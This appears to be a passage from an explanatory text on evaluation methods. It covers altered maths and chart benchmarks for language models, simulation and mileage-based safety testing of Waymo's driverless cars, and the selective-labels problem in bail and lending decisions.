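For many mathematical problems, nobody has to judge the new label, because a program can calculate it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 test problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. One problem concerns a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. To turn this into a template, replace the numbers with variables, so that a call of m minutes costs p a minute for the first t minutes and q a minute after that. The answer program then calculates

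cost = p × t + q × (m − t)

A generator draws new values, for example p = $0.80, t = 15, q = $0.30 and m = 40, and the program returns 12 + 7.50 = $19.50. If each of the four numbers can take 20 values, this one template yields 160,000 labelled questions.

The formula is correct only if the call lasts at least t minutes. For an 8-minute call at the original prices, it gives 6 − 1 = $5.00, but the correct cost is 8 × 0.60 = $4.80. A template that lacks one such condition can mislabel thousands of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote these conditions into their templates and checked that each template gave the original answer for the original numbers. They also reviewed ten generated questions per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

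Writing templates by hand is slow, which is partly why GSM-Symbolic has only 100. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the template, generator and answer program for each problem. Covering all 1,319 GSM8K test problems cost about $100. They did the same for harder math competition problems, and expert auditors who solved 220 of the resulting questions without seeing the code found no errors.

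The labels were less reliable when GPT-5 changed the calculation as well as the numbers. Adding a charge to the phone problem, for instance, would require a new formula, with no known answer to check it against. Auditors at first accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 such problems, or 75%. Some answer programs mishandled boundary cases, and some questions could be read two ways. Repairs raised the share of usable problems to 95%.

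### Reasoning or recall?

Altered problems mainly test whether a model can work out an answer or has only learned what such answers usually look like. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One was addition, which they moved from base 10 to base 9, where the only digits are 0 to 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives 100.

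GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but did much worse in base 9. Across the 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models usually beat guessing under the altered rules, but consistently did worse than under the normal ones. The team also checked that the models understood the new rules by asking simple questions, such as which number comes next in the unfamiliar base. This check can rule out a misunderstanding, but not the possibility that the altered task is harder. A person who adds fluently in base 10 would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too.

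*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and in how often people solved them. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one about 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost little or nothing. Since the two sets were about equally difficult, the lower scores are good evidence that some models had overfitted to GSM8K.

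GSM-Symbolic drew a more dramatic conclusion from weaker evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of their 100 questions and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning, and suggested that some models might have seen the original questions in training.

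They also found it telling that a model's score varied between versions, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. But each version has only 100 questions. If a model gets 80% of questions right and its errors are independent, its score will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 versions will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance alone could therefore explain the variation, though not why most models did better on the original questions. The results also provide little evidence about large models. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* notes that all but one of the models with public weights had 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, which is small for a language model. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

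### Are five small kiwis relevant?

Accuracy fell much further in the same study when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but should not have affected the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. The largest drop was 65 points, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

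A model that uses the extra clause may be reasoning badly, or it may reasonably be treating everything mentioned in a problem as relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 blog post, tried to separate these explanations. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. One accepted clause mentioned a bulk discount that the customer's order was too small to earn. In one rejected clause, some of a player's three-point baskets had later been ruled two-pointers, which could well change the total.

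With all 945 clauses, the drop was close to the one in the original study. With only the 117 irrelevant ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. This result would be too favourable if the language model used as auditor discarded the clauses that mislead language models, as it might. But when Claude Opus did the audit, it kept about three times as many clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

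Wrong or doubtful labels therefore probably explain much of GPT-4o's original loss. They do not explain all the original errors, since the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small kiwis count toward that total.

### Letters in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers may disagree about what an altered task measures even when the labels are beyond dispute, as they have with letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string analogies.

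Letter-string analogy puzzles and the ordinary alphabet are both common on the web. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order with each question. Suppose the order begins "h q d x m b t". If "h q d x" changes to "h q d m", then "q d x m" should change to "q d x b". People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did markedly worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability did not extend far beyond familiar material.

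In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to convert letters into positions, it did about as well as people.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions, but counting may not have been the only obstacle. In the example above, the solver needs only the next letter in a printed list, and Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name it. Counting matters more in puzzles where the letters are two or more places apart. Converting letters to numbers also removes the unfamiliarity that the test was meant to create, because "1 2 3 4" is already familiar. A more decisive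 test would give people and models the same puzzles with different gaps between letters. If counting is the problem, the models should fall behind people mainly where the gaps are large.

### Puzzles that are too long or have no solution

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles and made each puzzle harder by increasing its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also wrote fewer intermediate steps as they approached that size. Giving them the solution method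 did not prevent the collapse, and the researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected to two features of the test. First, the models had to list every move. With 15 disks there are 32,767 moves, which would need about 330,000 tokens (pieces of words) at roughly ten per move, while the study allowed 64,000. In a small trial, models did well when Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves. Second, the study counted failures to solve impossible versions of a river-crossing puzzle as errors. In the puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat that holds three, under rules about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution with six or more pairs.

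The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those items should not have counted. The objection about length explains less of the failure. By the same estimate, the list of moves exceeds 64,000 tokens only with 13 or more disks, but accuracy had already collapsed at about ten, where the list needs about 10,000 tokens. Asking for a program avoids the long list, but it also makes recall easier, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi.

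Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages. The models of early 2025 therefore did have trouble with long solutions, though they may still have known the method. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks only 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% of the time. With a probability of 0.99, it almost never does. Showing the model one position at a time and asking for the next move would test whether it knows the method separately from whether it can avoid slips.

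### Separating novelty from difficulty

As with the tissue slides from a new hospital, a lower score on altered problems may reflect novelty or difficulty. Researchers can separate the two by making the same kind of alteration to problems the model is unlikely to know. If the alteration adds difficulty, accuracy should fall on these too. Cheng and colleagues did this with 16 models from 2025, using their automatically generated variants.

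AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and its problems circulate widely online. The problems in Beyond-AIME are at least as hard but much less widely used.

| Source of problems | Number of original problems | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on variants (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9 | 95.2 | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3 | 57.3 | −1.0 |
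| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2 | 72.1 | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5 | 70.3 | −14.2 |

Changing the numbers in GSM8K problems no longer lowers models' accuracy. The models may still have seen the original problems, since a model that can solve a problem gains little from having seen it. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model scored 91.7% on the test after training on GSM8K's training problems and 91.9% after training on the test problems themselves.

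On AIME 2024, all 16 models did worse on the variants. If the rewriting made AIME problems harder by as much as it did Beyond-AIME problems, familiarity accounts for about 13 points of the 14-point drop. The drop was half as large on the 2025 problems, although the rewriting changed them by about as much. This fits the explanation, since the 2025 problems had been public for less time. The pattern was the same when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants.

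This evidence is good but rests on few problems. Cheng and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 points for the AIME 2024 drop, but it reflects only the differences between models. Each year has 30 problems, so a drop of 14 points is about four problems and a drop of 7 points is about two. A few originals whose numbers happened to allow a shortcut could account for much of the difference between the years. In one example, the original problem used a square grid and the variant used one that wasn't square, but a model carried over a step that works only for squares. That could be a sign of recall, but a grid that isn't square may also be harder.

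Altered problems can also be easier than the originals. AMO-Bench is a collection of olympiad problems chosen because strong models found them difficult. GPT-5 changed the calculations to make the problems harder, but average accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. The new problems had not been selected for difficulty. They also had to have answers that a program could compute, which may have favoured problems that a model can solve by trying every case.

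### Charts redrawn with new data

Altering a chart introduces another possible cause of error, because the program that changes the data also has to redraw the picture. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to convert published charts into data and drawing code, and people checked the difficult cases. The program then drew each chart once with the original data and ten times with new data, and calculated the new answers from the data. This produced variants for 440 questions from three collections. The table shows average accuracy for nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

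| Collection | Original chart (%) | Redrawn, same data (%) | Redrawn, new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| CharXiv | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 |

The middle column, which gives accuracy on charts redrawn with their original data, is the control. On CharXiv, redrawing made the charts easier to read, so accuracy with new data was higher than on the original charts but 3.4 points lower than on the redrawn ones. On ChartMuseum, redrawing made almost no difference, and the new data lowered accuracy by 12 points.

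When the commercial models had answered a ChartMuseum question correctly for the original chart, they were right on 58% of the variants with new data. They gave a new wrong answer on 33% and repeated the old answer, now incorrect, on 9%. The repeated answers could come from recall, but they could also occur because the new chart looks much like the old one. A new wrong answer suggests that the model tried to read the chart and failed. We would expect some decline in any case, because the models answered some of the original questions correctly by luck.

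Some of the new charts were definitely harder. In one, the line peaked in a month that was not labelled on the axis, so the model had to infer the month. In the original, the peak month was labelled. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of harder variants. They have no set of equally difficult charts that the models are unlikely to have seen, which would be the equivalent of Beyond-AIME.

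A problem's release date can provide firmer evidence. Cheng and colleagues propose making variants of two sets of problems, one published before the models' training data were collected and one published afterwards. The models cannot have seen the newer set, so any drop in accuracy on its variants must come from added difficulty or chance. If familiarity caused the drop on AIME 2024, accuracy should fall only on variants of the older set.

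## Driverless cars: rare events and simulated crashes

Test cases for driverless cars are harder to produce than altered arithmetic problems, which a program can generate by the thousands without endangering anyone. The most informative cases are serious crashes, which are rare and which developers may not cause on purpose. Developers can count crashes in ordinary driving, but they must drive an enormous distance to observe enough of them. They use simulators and test tracks to test dangerous situations.

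### How many miles are enough?

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability F of a death, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If F equals the human rate, this probability falls to 5% when

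n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, and the chance of none would be about e⁻³, or 5%. A fleet more dangerous than human drivers would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

That is the minimum requirement. By the same reasoning, a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because about (1.96/0.20)² = 96 deaths would have to occur first.

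| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the smallest distance in the deaths column and 500 years to cover the largest, 11 billion miles. Today's fleets are bigger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million in March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo's total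 is enough to compare injury rates, but at that pace the fleet would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles.

### Old miles and new software

The calculation also assumes that the cars' software stays the same. If developers pool miles from several versions, the result applies to the versions' average, weighted by the miles each one drove. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, but the current version drove only the last 10 million. Those 10 million miles alone rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

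An update can also introduce a fault. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, covered only software from the release of August 20 up to that of November 5. If the August release introduced the fault, earlier driving could not have revealed it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so the technology may now differ from what it was when the fleet drove many of its miles.

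Miles driven before an update are still some evidence about the new version, since many updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But somebody has to judge which behaviour is unchanged, because the mileage total doesn't show it. It would be better to know what the new version would have done on the old drives, but that outcome is counterfactual because only the old version drove them.

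### Replaying a recorded drive

The simplest way to estimate it is to feed the recorded camera, radar and laser data to the new software. This works well for perception. If the old version missed a pedestrian, developers can check whether the new version detects the pedestrian in the same images.

Replay becomes inaccurate once the new version would steer or brake differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The new version detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After t seconds it is 1.5t² metres behind its recorded position. The recorded images no longer match what its cameras would capture, and the car behind keeps to its recorded path because nothing in the recording made its driver brake. After about 3.2 seconds the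 two cars occupy the same place, and the replay shows a crash that a real driver would probably have prevented.

The error can also hide a danger. If another driver swerved to avoid the old version's car, they will swerve in the replay too, even if the new version's manoeuvre would have left them less time to react. Replaying a recorded conversation with a new language model has the same problem when the new model's answer differs from the recorded one.

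### Other drivers who react

In a reactive simulation, a model controls the other road users. The model may be a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, or a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The simulator also has to recalculate what the driverless car's sensors would detect from its new position.

The result now depends on the model of the other driver. In the example, suppose the driver behind brakes as hard as the car in front, but starts r seconds later. Both cars need the same braking distance, so the 15-metre gap shrinks by 15r metres. The cars stop 3 metres apart if the reaction time is 0.8 seconds, but collide if it is 1.2 seconds. A developer who assumes attentive drivers will therefore get a better safety result than one who assumes distracted drivers, even with the same software in the car under test.

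Recorded drives contain few emergencies, so developers also generate scenes. They can alter a recording so that a pedestrian steps out half a second earlier or a van blocks the view, or have a generative model redraw the scene at night or in rain. A program can turn one near miss into thousands of tests. But failures in these tests can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody knows how often each generated scene would occur on real roads. A generator trained mostly on ordinary traffic may also depict emergencies badly, much as a model that edits disease out of an X-ray can remove a chest drain too.

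Closed-track tests use a real car, with real sensors and brakes. Staff can pull a dummy into its path or send a professional driver through a red light, then repeat the manoeuvre at different speeds. Kalra and Paddock note that laboratory tests suit parts such as airbags because engineers can define and recreate the conditions in which they work. Traffic is much less predictable, and each staged scene takes people, space and time, so track tests can cover few situations. However, engineers can use them to check the simulator. If the simulated car stops 3 metres before a dummy and the real one stops 1 metre before it, the simulator is wrong about something, such as the brakes or how soon the sensors detect the dummy.

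### Waymo's software in 72 fatal crashes

Real crashes provide dangerous test scenes that are known to be possible. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) simulates Waymo's software in place of drivers involved in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran driverless taxis.

They started with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. Records were available for 92, and the road had changed too much at one site. They simulated only the first two participants in each crash, and left out pedestrians, motorcyclists, lorries and cars with trailers because Waymo's car could not take their place. They also left out participants on roads missing from Waymo's map or with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, one at a time.

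An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and similar evidence, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The simulation needed a further adjustment. If the original driver had been speeding, Waymo's car would drive more slowly, reach the spot later and miss the crash without having reacted to anything. For most two-vehicle crashes, Scanlon and colleagues therefore aligned the two vehicles as follows:

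1. They found the point at which the original driver began to brake or swerve, and extended both vehicles' paths as if neither driver had reacted.
2. They worked out where and when those paths would cross.
3. They let Waymo's car approach at its own normal speed, timed so that it would still collide if it ignored the other vehicle.
4. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let the software drive.

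They ran each case five times and kept the worst result. The table separates initiators, whose unexpected move began the sequence, from responders, who had to react to it.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because software that obeys signals and stays in its lane will not repeat most of the original drivers' mistakes, such as running red lights, drifting off the road or turning in front of oncoming traffic. The software may make other mistakes, but a collection of crashes that people caused contains no examples of them. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on other tests for faults specific to the software.

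The responder results are better evidence of how the car handles danger. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit it from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path too late for it to stop. In one of these, the car hit the other vehicle at 29 miles per hour, compared with 51 for the human driver, which reduced the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. With only 39 simulations, the 82% success rate has a confidence interval of about 67% to 91%.

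These crashes were in the sample because the people involved had failed to avoid them. An attentive, sober driver might have avoided many of them too. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in other work, but the 82% compares it only with the people who crashed.

### What the other driver does

Scanlon and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not react, even if the real one had braked or swerved. They call this generally conservative, since drivers often take some action before a crash. The simulation may include collisions that a real driver would have prevented.

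The simulation also holds the other driver's earlier decisions fixed. Someone who turned left because they misjudged a speeding car might have waited, or turned safely, if the approaching car had kept to the limit. This assumption, too, makes Waymo's results look worse. But the simulation also omits crashes that might happen because a person misreads a driverless car's intentions, and that no human driver would have been in.

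Other simplifications favour Waymo. The police records seldom showed where the surrounding traffic was, so most simulations left it out, and it could not block the sensors' view. The simulated sensors performed as real ones do on average, although a crash may depend on an unusually late detection. These simplifications matter most for the 12 responder crashes that the car avoided only by braking or steering hard, some of them narrowly. Repeating each simulation five times does not test their effect, because the reconstruction was the same every time.

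### Comparing simulation with the road

Developers can measure a simulator's realism one part at a time. Waymo checked whether its simulated sensors performed as the real sensors had in recorded drives. To test the simulated behaviour of other drivers, developers can start many simulations from the same recorded moment and count how many resemble what happened next. Suppose a driver really stopped 12 metres behind another car. If 30 of 100 simulations end with a gap of 10 to 14 metres, the model's probability for the real outcome is about 0.3. Averaging the logarithms of such probabilities over thousands of moments gives a realism score. But nearly all those moments come from ordinary driving, so a model can score well and still be wrong about how people behave just before a crash.

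A more direct test is to compare simulated safety with crashes on the road, and Waymo's published crash record allows a rough version of this. For each type of crash, the table shows how often the software avoided a collision in the 2021 simulations, counting initiators and responders together. It also compares Waymo's injury crashes over its 271.3 million driverless miles with Waymo's estimate for human drivers over the same distance.

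| Type of crash | Simulations with no collision | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Rear-end | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes are the main weakness in both sets of results. This agreement is encouraging but is a weak test of the simulations, since no software can do much to stop a car from being hit while it waits at a red light. The results are also only loosely comparable. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one city with software from February 2021, while the road figures cover all injury crashes in five areas, include any new kinds of crash that driverless cars cause, and count motorcycle crashes separately.

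### How good is the crash record?

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). It estimates the human figures from police records for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash count because an estimated 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

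The choice of human comparison matters more within individual cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates the human rate at 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found a larger reduction in Phoenix. Crash rates there were 76% lower than for human drivers, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's overall figure, over about 50 million miles, as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Both studies find a substantial benefit, but its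 size in a given city is much less certain.

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that does not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The company's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, and it accumulated those miles with many versions of its software. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026.

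### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways autonomously. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 this happened five more times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. The stated cause, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), was that the software might fail to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

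Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing a fix on June 16 (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026) and began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It then issued another recall (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

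Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to its count of injury crashes. That count can be low even while cars are driving into roadworks. The reconstructed crashes would not have revealed the problem either, because they excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

Waymo's cars had driven on freeways for years, and by June at the latest its engineers knew about this failure and had written a fix. The November events therefore do not show that Waymo had never tested its cars in freeway construction zones. Several explanations fit those events.

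The tests may have contained too few closures. If the corrected software wrongly entered one closure in 1,000, it would still have about a 61% chance of passing all 500 tests in a set of different simulated closures (0.999⁵⁰⁰). A large fleet could then encounter a closure that the software wrongly enters within weeks. The test scenes may also have been too simple. A closure with no other traffic would not show whether the software drives into it to avoid something else, which was part of the cause given in June. Or the simulator may have made cones and signs easier to recognise than they are at night on a real freeway.

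The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at the same closure in November. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a road layout, the next will probably do so too. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that each mile is an independent trial. If failures tend to come in threes, a fleet needs three times as many failure-free miles to rule out the same failure rate, because the failures would occur on only a third as many separate occasions.

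Waymo could narrow down the explanations by running the November software in simulations of the April and May closures. If the software still drove into them, the correction had failed on known cases. If it no longer did, engineers could rebuild the November closure on a track with real cones and signs, and simulate the same layout. A failure on the track but not in the simulator would suggest a fault in the simulator. If the car failed in both, the simulator could have revealed the problem, and the earlier tests had probably lacked a closure like the November one.

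## Bail, loans and advertisements: outcomes that were never observed

A court learns how a defendant behaves on bail only if a judge grants release, and a bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. Such data have selective labels, meaning that past decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data therefore come from the decision system people hope to improve. Nobody can simulate whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial, whereas Waymo can simulate what its car would have done in somebody else's crash.

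### What the bank cannot see

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look alike in a bank's records. A loan officer interviews them and learns that 200 are about to lose their jobs, so the officer refuses those 200 and lends to the other 800. A model that has only the records predicts that all 1,000 will repay.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay (model right) | Would default (model wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
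| Approved | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Refused | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 84% |

The bank can fill in only the first row, so it measures an accuracy of 95%. If it then dismissed the officer and lent to everyone the model approved, the default rate would rise from 5% to 16%. From its own data, the bank can conclude only that the model is right about between 760 and 960 of the 1,000 applicants, because anywhere from none to all of the 200 refused applicants might have repaid.

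The problem arises because the officer used information that isn't in the records. If the officer had refused most applicants with low recorded incomes but accepted a few, the bank could count those few more heavily, a method called importance weighting. No weighting can correct for the job losses, because the records don't show them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that loan applicants also have private information, which they may use when deciding whether to accept the terms offered.

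### Lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares a model with New York City judges who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date, which is the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. The team trained the model on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, using their age, current charge and criminal record.

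Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known about it and thought jail too harsh. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues used a natural experiment. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The same five researchers describe the resulting method, contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In the New York data it works as follows:

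1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released. These judges released 82.9% of their defendants, and court records show how each one behaved.
2. Jail the riskiest of them, according to the model, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges. For the second most lenient fifth, that rate is 76.3%.
3. Compare the missed court dates that remain with those in the stricter judges' own cases.

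None of these steps requires knowing what a jailed defendant would have done, because the model only sends more people to jail, and people in jail can't skip their court dates.

The second most lenient judges jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100 than the most lenient judges did, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of additional defendants, but using the model's ranking to choose them, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. With that ranking, jailing only 2.8 more in every 100 would have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction.

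This comparison could overstate the model's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky people in the courtroom, because the model starts from their choices. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges. It accurately predicted the behaviour of defendants released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had picked out unusually safe people, the model would have underestimated the risk of the defendants other judges released.

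Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule that releases people whom all the judges jailed, only one that jails more people than the most lenient judges do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic, and works out formally what can be inferred about the missing labels from differences between decision-makers.

### Tattoos and other things judges see

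Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model ranked all defendants by their risk of missing a court date and judges followed the ranking. At the current release rate, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, the number of people in jail could fall by about 42% with no increase in missed dates. Judges may also have been trying to prevent re-arrests, and the same ranking would reduce those by 11%.

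This policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the team had to fill in their outcomes. They used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, assuming that the two groups would behave alike. The same assumption failed for the loan officer. The team gives the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that isn't recorded in the data. If judges never release young defendants with the tattoo, the filled-in outcomes for young defendants come entirely from those without it, and the model's policy looks safer than it is.

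The natural experiment limits how wrong the filled-in outcomes can be. Suppose that of 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges overall release 75, while the most lenient judges would release 90. The defendants whom the lenient judges release miss court at the predicted rate, so the 20% risk can be kept for 15 of the 25 jailed defendants, which gives three missed court dates. In the worst case, the other ten would all miss court, bringing the total among the 25 to 13 instead of the expected five.

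Under this worst-case assumption, 58% of the estimated reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing remain. The policy would still cut missed dates by about 14% or the jail population by about 19%. More than half of the reduction in missed dates remains because it comes mainly from jailing high-risk people whom judges released and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

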